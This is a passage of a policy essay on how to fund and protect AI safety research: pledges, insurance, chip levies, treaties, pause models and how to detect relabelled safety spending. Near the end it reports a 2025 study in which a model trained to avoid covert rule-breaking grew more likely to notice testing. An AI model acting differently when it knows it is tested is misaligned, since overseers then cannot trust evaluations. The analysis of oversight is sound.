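up to a maximum of 1. Here $\Delta$ is the winner's lead in capability over the next firm, and $e$ measures how bad it is to lose the race, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster. The firms pledge the share $\tau$ of the prize, and $d$ measures how much they dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and $e$ is 0.6. Without a pledge, the winner's safety is 50%. If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes they mostly approve of ($d = 0.2$), the winner's safety rises to 90%. The pledge reduces the gap between winning and losing, so a firm has less reason to skimp on safety.

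This kind of clause binds no firm until every competitor has signed, so no firm risks being the only one to give up profits. In the model, firms rarely want to leave the agreement once they learn who is ahead. But no one holds the money in the meantime, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such enormous profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause could lead a developer to pay for safety research this year only by changing what the developer expects to gain from the race.

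### Compulsory insurance and losses nobody can cover

A government could instead require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. With its own money at stake, the insurer could inspect a company and charge more if its safety team were small, as boiler insurers have done with factories since the 19th century. The premium would turn a distant risk into a cost that managers see every year. But insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Its effect on safety therefore depends heavily on how well the insurer can judge the risk.

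Insurers have little evidence for pricing the risk of AI catastrophes. In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could be uninsurable.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined limited insurance with a cap on the industry's liability. Today each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Since every owner would pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers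 in a similar pool might watch one another's safety spending more closely than any regulator could.

The cap on such a pool can be far lower than the damage from an accident. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, or more than ten times what the American pool could pay. An AI disaster could be much worse. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so an accident that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had about $700 billion of capital in 2024 to cover every kind of risk. A developer worth $2 trillion could not pay either, because its shares would collapse after such an accident. Compensation would also be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone, because there would be no survivors to claim it.

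A company that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and a 1 in 10 chance of a minor accident that reveals the same weakness. The expected catastrophic loss is $100 million. To make the developer bear that expected loss, a court would have to charge an extra $1 billion after the minor accident, which a large developer could pay.

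The remedy relies on dangerous systems failing in small ways first and on judges estimating probabilities that experts dispute. It would not help with a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do serious harm. Compulsory insurance and punitive damages also reward whatever lowers claims in the next few years, and that is more likely to be monitoring and security than long-term research.

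### A levy on chips

All AI developers need advanced chips, and few companies make them, so a tax on chips would be hard to avoid. Gan notes that Jones ends a paper on how much to spend against AI risk by asking whether such a tax should pay for safety research. Even a low rate would raise a lot compared with what governments now spend on it. A 1% charge on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending alone would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026, nine times the yearly maximum Congress set for the American testing centre.

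Nvidia and its largest customers would fight the levy. Developers could reasonably object that a tax on every chip also falls on hospitals and universities that pose no danger. But the US government has already shown it is willing to charge for chips. President Trump said the government would take 25% of the revenue from the H200 chips he let Nvidia sell in China, though he did not reserve any of it for AI safety.

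Collecting money is easier than making sure it is spent as intended. In 1998 the large tobacco companies agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of smoking. The settlement set no rules for how the states should spend the money. In recent years the states have put less than 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes into programmes that prevent smoking or help people quit. A chip levy that went into a government's general budget would probably do as little for safety research. If the levy went into a fund under Congress's yearly control, the money could pile up unspent, as the nuclear waste fees did.

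## Treaties and pressure from other governments

A government that imposes a chip levy or requires a share of compute to be used for safety can later repeal the law. A treaty can make repeal harder, because other governments may be harmed by it and respond. A treaty can also help ministers who want to resist lobbying from their own industry, since they can point to the commitment they have already made to other countries.

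### Why a government would bind itself against a lobby

In 1998 the economists Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare asked why a government would sign a trade agreement that stops it from protecting an industry that supports it. The government in their model values both public welfare and what lobbies give it, such as campaign money. An industry that wants a tariff must offer enough support to make up for the harm the tariff will do.

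However, the industry pays only for harm that the government could still avoid. Investors who expected the tariff have already built too many factories in the protected industry, with money that would have produced more elsewhere, and nobody compensates the government for that waste. If the government signs the agreement before they invest, they don't expect protection and don't build the extra factories.

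Let $R$ be what the tariff is worth to the industry, $D$ the damage it does once the factories exist, and $E$ the earlier waste. The government counts a dollar of public welfare as $a$ dollars of lobby support. The industry must pay at least $aD$, which leaves a surplus of $R - aD$ for the two to divide. If the government gets a share $\sigma$ of that surplus, it does better by signing when

$$aE > \sigma\,(R - aD)$$

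Suppose the tariff is worth 10 to the industry, the damage is 4, the earlier waste is 2, and $a$ is 1. The surplus is 6. A government that gets a quarter of the surplus gains 1.5 from lobbying but loses 2 through the waste, so it signs. A government that gets half gains 3, which is more than the 2 it loses, so it doesn't sign. Governments that lobbies reward well therefore stay out of such agreements. Governments that care enough about the public to reject the tariff without an agreement also stay out, because they have nothing to gain by signing.

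In a 2007 version, Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare let lobbies influence the agreement itself. Tariffs then fall partly at once and partly over time, because investors need time to move their money out of the protected industry, and investors who can move it have less reason to fight the agreement.

The argument applies to AI if developers invest because they expect weak safety rules. Once they have built data centres for rapid capability research, strict rules would leave some of that equipment idle, so they lobby more and the government finds it harder to refuse them. An early treaty would discourage this investment. But much of it has already happened, as Anthropic's contracts of up to $807 billion show. A phased treaty would therefore probably meet less resistance now than an immediate one.

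The model also predicts who will not sign. President Trump's political allies include major AI investors, and he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because he also calls AI "almost completely good" and may simply believe that rules would do harm.

### Winning approval at home

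A government that wants a treaty still has to get it approved at home. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with other governments and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would win domestic approval a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

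A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more. It also makes failure more likely, and a government may break a promise it meant to keep if the legislature votes the deal down, which Putnam called involuntary defection. An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 voted, the 56 Democrats in the new Senate would need 11 Republicans to join them.

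Foreign demands can also enlarge a win-set. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that influential officials in each government already wanted the measure foreigners were demanding but had been losing the argument at home, and the summit gave them a reason to reopen it.

American presidents can make executive agreements with other countries without Senate approval, but a later president can usually cancel them alone. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump took the country out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. A safety budget backed by an agreement with the same history would have lost that backing twice in six years.

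### What lenders have obtained with conditions

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions to its loans, such as a smaller budget deficit, and pays in instalments after checking progress. The economist Tony Killick examined 305 IMF programmes from 1979 to 1993 and found that 53% ended with a substantial part of the money undrawn. This figure is only a rough measure of broken promises, because some countries recovered and no longer needed the money, while others missed conditions and received a waiver.

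Domestic politics seems to explain much of why some IMF programmes succeeded and others failed. Anna Ivanova and three colleagues at the IMF studied programmes from the 1990s and reported in 2003 that strong special interests in parliament and political instability made failure more likely. The number of conditions and the IMF's effort made little difference. Outside conditions therefore worked worst where powerful lobbies opposed them, which is where governments most need help.

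IMF agreements worked better as political cover for a government that already wanted to act. The political scientist James Vreeland describes how Uruguay turned to the IMF in 1990 even though it had comfortable foreign reserves. President Luis Lacalle wanted to cut the deficit but lacked support in the legislature. Once he had an agreement with the IMF, legislators who rejected his plan would also be rejecting the IMF, which might frighten investors.

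Governments have also abandoned agreed policies after receiving the money. In early February 2022, the IMF approved about $1 billion for Pakistan. Later that month, Prime Minister Imran Khan, who was facing an attempt to remove him, cut and froze fuel prices, contrary to the programme. The IMF withheld the next instalment. The next government raised prices from May and received more money in August. Paying in instalments limited the damage, but only because Pakistan still needed more money.

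Outside money can prolong a dispute. In 1996, Alessandra Casella and Barry Eichengreen added foreign aid to Alesina and Drazen's war-of-attrition model. The groups settle sooner if donors both decide on the aid and deliver it early, but if either step comes late, each group has a reason to hold out for the money, and reform takes longer than it would have without aid.

The effect of foreign money also depends on what it pays for. In the earlier example of the testing institute, the stalemate lasted six months on average. If a foreign government covered half of each side's monthly loss, the average would double to twelve months. If it instead paid half of the institute's bill, winning would be worth only half as much, and the average would fall to three months.

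No lender can put this kind of pressure on the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. Conditional payments could still help poorer countries set up testing institutes, if donors make each year's payment only after the staff are in place.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main group, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened the schedule and ended almost all CFC production in industrial countries by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the treaty's members have phased out about 98% of the controlled chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

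The treaty used trade limits to give members a reason to meet each deadline. Members could not buy the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either, so a country lost more by staying out as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett considers these limits central to the treaty's success because they made joining each country's best choice.

The Montreal Protocol also led richer countries to help pay for other countries' compliance. China and India declined to join in 1987, partly because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals would cost more. In 1990 richer members created a fund to cover poorer members' extra cost of complying, and both countries joined within two years. The fund had received more than $4 billion by the early 2020s. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production, other members limited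 its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped production in 2000.

The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on because DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes, and American producers already feared domestic regulation. Governments therefore faced less organised resistance than they would from AI developers, who have no substitute product to sell if a treaty slows capability research.

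Scientists could also detect cheating from abroad. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Cuts to safety research produce no emissions that other countries could measure.

A treaty on AI could copy the trade limits by denying advanced chips to countries outside it. The United States has already imposed most of this penalty on China without a treaty, by restricting chip exports, and it tightened the rules again on November 16, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An offer to lift the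 restrictions might still attract China, but American officials see them as protecting their country's lead.

### What AI agreements require governments to spend

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can choose how to cover private companies, and national security is exempt. Ratifying governments must also give their oversight bodies the resources needed to do the work, but the treaty specifies no amount and sets no fine. A minister could use this requirement to defend a regulator's budget, but would struggle to prove that a particular cut breached it.

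The international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in 2024, is even looser. Members cooperate on testing methods but have no duty to fund their own institutes. At the first meeting, members and other funders announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Some of it was to come from the American aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed in July 2025.

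The most important negotiation is between the United States and China. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries of the agreement. The summaries are nearly identical, apart from the term "super intelligence" in the American one, and neither mentions spending.

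The planned US-China channel for AI incidents had no starting date, and neither side had specified which incidents it would cover (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). It could indirectly lead to a little spending. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

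In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

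In its account of the meeting between Xi and Trump, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The two presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The talks may be useful without binding anyone. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts rather than bargaining over concessions. Experts who know one another could prevent a misunderstanding during an accident. But without concessions, neither government has made a promise that the other could hold it to, so for now the talks put no pressure on either country's safety budget.

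### When two rivals would accept a pause

Whether a stronger agreement is possible depends on what each government fears most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If both fear catastrophe enough, they pause without a treaty. If both fear defeat more, they race even though they expect it to end badly. Between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

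A treaty helps most in that middle case, because inspections can provide the trust that is missing. Trump's public view is closer to the fear of defeat. He said on November 20 that the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

### Safety research as a term of the treaty

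A treaty could oblige each country to do a certain amount of safety research, and inspectors could check that it was done. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how such a requirement would affect a pause agreed between a leading country and one six months behind. In the model, both countries stop capability research for 36 months and continue safety research, but each can cheat by secretly restarting capability research.

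If the follower started cheating when the pause began, it would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. It would make most of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work, and would have less left to learn as it caught up. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

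In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 from a race. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. The gain from cheating ($B$) is therefore 0.7 and the penalty ($C$) is 2.2, so the condition $qC \geq B$ requires inspectors to have at least a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time.

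Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At the assumed price, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of discovery only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the follower can catch up in less time than that, so the inspections needed to keep the agreement would cost more than 1.5.

Gan assumes that the follower would otherwise accumulate safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The extra term requires the follower to match the leader's rate for as long as both comply. Over a full 36-month pause, this lowers the modelled risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. The value of restraint to each country rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each is willing to pay more for inspections. Cooperation can then survive a delay of up to 5.4 months in discovering a breach, and it holds until month 25.5.

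| Version of the model | Period in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | To month 18.9 |
| With matched safety research | To month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | To month 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Risks taken from the scenario itself | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |

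The 1.6% figure requires both countries to comply for all 36 months, but the agreement with matched research becomes unsustainable after about 25 months. Completing the pause would require cheaper inspections or some other improvement in addition to matched research.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The 2.3% and 1.6% figures depend on the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% risk from unrestrained development. The bargaining part of the model uses lower risks, with a 10% chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint. Gan cut that 10% to 6.8%, the same proportional reduction as in the scenario's risk, and used the result to calculate month 25.5.

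Under the scenario's own risk assumptions, a race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after safety research has made a race less dangerous.

The risk estimates also assume that all danger ends when one country reaches the final level of capability, for instance because that country then protects everyone. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7%. The extra term helps only if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspections by less than 27%. Inspectors would have to confirm that the research was real, which is harder than counting chips.

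An AI accident in either of the two countries could harm the other, so each has reason to care about its rival's safety spending. A treaty that specified that spending would give each government both the right and a motive to object if the other's finance minister tried to cut it. No current agreement between the two countries specifies safety spending.

### Pressure against safety rules

Foreign governments can also push for weaker rules. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. He was threatening to use the same control over chips that might enforce a safety treaty.

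US pressure on the EU increased in late 2025. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December the US trade representative named nine European companies, including SAP and Mistral, that could face retaliatory restrictions. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

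It is hard to say how much American pressure changed European AI rules. Most of the threats concerned online platforms and competition law. The code of practice and the duties it covers went ahead despite the American letter. The Commission did propose postponing the high-risk rules, but it made that proposal five days before Lutnick's visit, after months of requests from European companies.

Canada provides a clearer case, although it concerned a tax. On June 27, 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. A country that sells much of what it produces to the United States could find a levy on AI developers just as hard to keep.

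Trade agreements can also make weak oversight permanent. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, stops each government from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling software. It exempts specific investigations and inspections, which would cover many audits of AI models, but a rule requiring routine access to every model's code before release might still breach the agreement. By Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare's reasoning, an industry that expects less friendly governments later has good reason to want such clauses now.

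### Leaving a treaty, and whether voters should be bound

Most treaties let members leave. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target and its government put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before Canada could be held to account for missing the target. Leaving this way reduces the penalty $C$ to whatever harm the exit does to a country's reputation and its relations with other countries.

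That harm may be small when the promise was to a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking such a promise, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Officials and their aims also change, so a rival that trusts the present government may not trust the next. And a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that expects AI to make it much richer and stronger. All three doubts apply to a promise to keep paying for safety research.

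Leaving a treaty is less attractive when it brings an immediate penalty. A country that left the Montreal Protocol had to give a year's notice and would then have faced the protocol's limits on trade with non-members. Governments can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention with about three months' notice and would lose no trade.

Some critics object that a government should not use foreign pressure to impose policies it failed to win support for at home. For example, the experts who negotiated Italy's entry into the euro hoped that it would force decisions voters and parties had resisted. Vreeland makes a related complaint about IMF programmes, which he estimates reduced workers' share of income in manufacturing. A government that used the IMF's conditions to deflect blame for its policies therefore also passed much of the cost to people with little say in the deal.

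Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied to this kind of objection in 2009, arguing that international institutions can make a democracy work better when they help a broad public resist small, well-organised interests. Legislators already give up some control for this purpose when they create an independent court or central bank. A treaty that protected safety research from developers' lobbyists would have a similar justification, provided the public wanted the research.

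The reply is persuasive for a published treaty that a legislature has debated and approved. It does not apply to an understanding like the one in Shenzhen, which has no text for voters to judge. It also does not justify fixing a sum for decades, since later voters may learn that the research is wasteful or that it needs far more money. Governments could meet both concerns by requiring a year's notice to leave. A newly elected government could still end the commitment, but it could not divert money already promised for that year.

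## Telling real safety spending from relabelled spending

A government could keep a treaty promise to spend a billion dollars on AI safety by renaming work it was already paying for. Relabelling other work as safety work can defeat any commitment device, because a trustee, regulator or foreign government has to rely on somebody's account of what the money bought.

The developer in the earlier example could gain $300 million by diverting its safety budget and would face a $1 billion penalty. If moving the money openly carried a 60% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $600 million, so the developer would keep its promise. But it could also move the money and go on calling the work safety research. If an inspector could prove that description false only 15% of the time, the expected penalty would fall to $150 million, and the developer would gain by relabelling. An honest rival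 would then pay for real safety work and get no more credit than the company that relabelled.

In a hypothetical case, a law requires a developer to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 15%. The developer reports 15%, but a third of that is relabelled capability research, so the real share is 10% and half of the required increase is missing. Under Gan's formula for the growth of safety knowledge, a real 15% share would speed up learning by 37% compared with the original 5%, while a 10% share would speed it up by only 21%.

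### How European governments met the 3% limit

Economists have studied this behaviour most closely in public finance, especially among governments trying to stay within the EU's deficit limit. *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord, 2004) lists the devices governments used and sorts them into one-off measures and creative accounting, though some, such as Italy's refundable euro tax, were both. One-off measures, such as selling a building or offering a tax amnesty, improve the budget for a year or so. Creative accounting lowers the reported deficit but does little or nothing for the government's net worth (what it owns minus what it owes).

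In a large example of creative accounting, France took 37.5 billion francs, about half a percent of GDP, from France Télécom in 1997 in return for taking over the company's pension obligations. The EU's statistical office approved counting the money as revenue, even though the state had accepted a matching debt to future pensioners. Other governments reclassified bodies such as hospitals as outside government. That is very close to relabelling, since the hospitals went on doing the same work.

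To find out when governments did this, Koen and van den Noord took the first deficit that each of 15 countries reported for each year from 1993 to 2003. They removed the effect of every device worth at least 0.1% of GDP, along with the proceeds of mobile-phone licence sales, to get what they called the bare deficit. Then they grouped the results by size and counted how often governments had used a device. The share was about a third when the bare deficit was below 2% of GDP, and two-thirds or more when it was above 6%. They fitted the pattern with a standard curve for probabilities,

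$$\frac{F}{N} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1D)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases with bare deficit $D$, and $F$ is the number of those in which the government used a device. The estimate of $b_1$ was positive and statistically significant, so governments further from the target resorted to devices more often.

Part of that relationship is built into the method. Removing a device raises the bare deficit, so cases with devices automatically move into the higher groups. Koen and van den Noord recognised this problem and tested another explanation that avoids it, based on how firmly each country's finance minister controlled the budget. Countries with weaker central control used more devices, on an index that ran from 5 for Italy to 15 for Britain. The difference appeared mainly when the bare deficit was above 3%, where the limit mattered. By analogy, an AI developer that lets each team label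 its own work will probably produce more false labels than one with a central office that has to defend the total.

Wehner, Alt and Lassen used the same data to study how budget transparency affected creative accounting. Public Finance Focus' *Below the line* reports that manipulation encouraged by elections reached about 1% of GDP, and that countries with opaque budgets turned to creative accounting when a downturn threatened larger deficits. More transparent countries generally followed the reporting rules but sometimes broke the deficit limit. A regulator should prefer an openly missed target to creative accounting, because it can see the miss and respond.

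In 2006 the economists Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found a way to detect manipulation of deficit figures without identifying each accounting trick. A government that runs a deficit of €10 billion should see its debt rise by about €10 billion. If debt rises by €15 billion, the other €5 billion came from something outside the reported deficit. The cause can be innocent, such as a change in exchange rates. But von Hagen and Wolff found that after the Stability and Growth Pact took effect, governments used these unexplained additions to debt as a substitute for reported deficits. They did this most with the part of the deficit caused by recession, which is especially painful to cut.

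*Accounting for One‑off Operations when Assessing Underlying Fiscal Positions*, an OECD working paper, treats unusual departures from the trend in a government's capital transfers as one-off operations, which avoids having to judge every transaction. An inspector of AI developers could look for similar breaks in safety spending. If the share of spending a company reported as safety jumped in the month a required minimum took effect, while the same people kept running the same experiments, the inspector could start by questioning that increase.

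### A target for research spending in China

A Chinese tax rule is a closer parallel to a minimum safety share. From 2008, a company could pay corporate tax at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, it spent more than a set share of its sales on research (3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the company's size). Zhao Chen and three colleagues reported in 2021 that many companies claimed research spending just above their threshold. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, which suggests that companies had relabelled ordinary costs as research.

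"Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China" studies a rule that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. It estimates that relabelling made up about 24% of reported research spending. The rule also increased genuine research, so a target that companies partly cheat on can still be worth having. Safety research may be easier to fake than research in general, because an inspector would have to judge what real AI research was for, as well as catch expenses, such as office rent, that weren't research at all.

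### Research that serves both purposes

The best-known example of research with two uses is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method in 2017 to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one with more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A developer could honestly have called this work either safety research or product development.

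Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, studied the problem in 2024 and called one version of it safetywashing, or presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, into a single number. They then checked how closely that number tracked the models' scores on tests that researchers used to measure safety.

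Scores rose almost in step with general ability on many of the safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its score on such a test just by building a more powerful model. Scores on other tests, such as those for telling users what they want to hear, did not follow general ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy followed general ability closely, while another measure of the same property hardly did.

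A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability, since people are safer when a model stops giving them false medical advice, whatever the reason for the improvement. But if scores improve anyway as models get stronger, the developer need not set aside money for that improvement, and the improvement is no evidence that it spent any. A low correlation does not by itself show that a test measures safety, because a test can be unrelated to both capability and any real danger.

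The models in that study are now far behind the frontier, so the individual correlations may have changed, but later work suggests that the measurement problem remains. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that many claimed to measure vague concepts such as harmlessness without defining them clearly, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

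### What Anthropic's accounts show

Company accounts are harder to manipulate than research labels because investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus. According to Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing, serving paying customers took at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost at most $640 million of that half-year's $8.95 billion, so they account for little of the rest.

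Anthropic's accounts do not list safety spending separately. The main costs listed are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, along with the training of new models, so if Anthropic moved $100 million from safety research to training its next model, none of these figures would change. The company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (filing, quoted in Gan), so it may not keep the records an inspector would want.

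New American accounting rules will not help much to tell real safety spending from relabelled spending. For financial years that begin after mid-December 2026, listed companies must break their costs down into categories such as pay and depreciation. The breakdown will show how much of a research budget goes on salaries, but not what the researchers work on.

Anthropic's own estimate that 6% of its AI research compute went to safety therefore remains the best figure, although Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. The percentage also depends on which compute is included in the total. Soni reports that the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. As a share of all Anthropic's compute, including what serves customers, the 6% becomes roughly 4%. All three percentages can be accurate, so a law that required "10% for safety" would have to define the total. Otherwise a developer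 could raise its percentage by reclassifying some research as customer service, which would shrink the total.

The rule for counting mixed projects can change the result even more. Suppose that 6% of a developer's research compute serves only safety, another 10% serves safety and capability equally, and the rest serves only capability. The safety share is 6% if mixed work counts as capability, 11% if the developer splits it, and 16% if it all counts as safety. Anthropic used the strictest of these rules. A regulator should do the same, because developers would then gain nothing by describing a capability project as half about safety. However, the strict rule discourages useful research that also has a commercial benefit.

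A regulator would also have to decide whether monitoring counts. Ghaffary described Anthropic's 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", although the company's figure covered safety work more broadly. Monitoring protects people, but it can use a lot of compute. If a developer's monitoring added 20% to the compute for all its research, as OpenAI's system does for the runs it monitors, monitoring would make up about 17% of the total (20 out of 120). That developer could meet a 15% minimum without employing anyone to study why models misbehave. Separate minimums for monitoring and research would prevent this.

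### Inputs, results and controls

An inspector can count what goes into safety work, test the models that come out, or examine the procedures in between.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: compute logs, staff lists, budgets | A team that loses its chips or people | Capability work with a safety label, and useless safety work |
| Results: tests of the models | A dangerous ability, or a safeguard that fails | How much the developer spent, and behaviour that changes under test |
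| Controls: audits of monitoring, security and release decisions | A rule that staff ignore, or a monitor that does not work | Cuts to research that no current procedure depends on |

Counting inputs would have settled the dispute about how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received, because the amount would have been in the logs. Gan points out that cloud providers can already tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder and requires someone to read the projects. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research relies more on people than on compute. An inspector who looked only at chips might not notice that a company had dismissed half its safety researchers.

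Inspectors may only need to review a sample of projects, which would be faster than reading them all. In the invented example, a third of the compute labelled as safety goes to capability research. Suppose an inspector draws 20 projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and reviewers recognise a relabelled project only half the time. Each draw then has a 1 in 6 chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 20 expose nothing is under 3%. Proving that a project was relabelled is harder, since the company's researchers can usually describe some benefit to safety. Reviewers would have a stronger case if the company had to record each project's purpose before starting it.

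Judging developers by their models' safety test results avoids arguments about what spending was for, but it is a weak measure of spending because a model may do well thanks to general progress. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained a model to avoid covert rule-breaking. The behaviour became much rarer, but the model also became more likely to notice it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to ordinary use. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic calls this possibility a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge safety, according to The Indian Express.

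Current measurements of the pace of AI progress are too imprecise for an inspector to detect relabelling. A developer that has really moved compute out of capability research should slow down, but only slightly. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting research from 50% to 40% of compute slows it by about 11%. If the developer relabels half of that cut, research slows by about 5%. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. It estimated about twice the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group.

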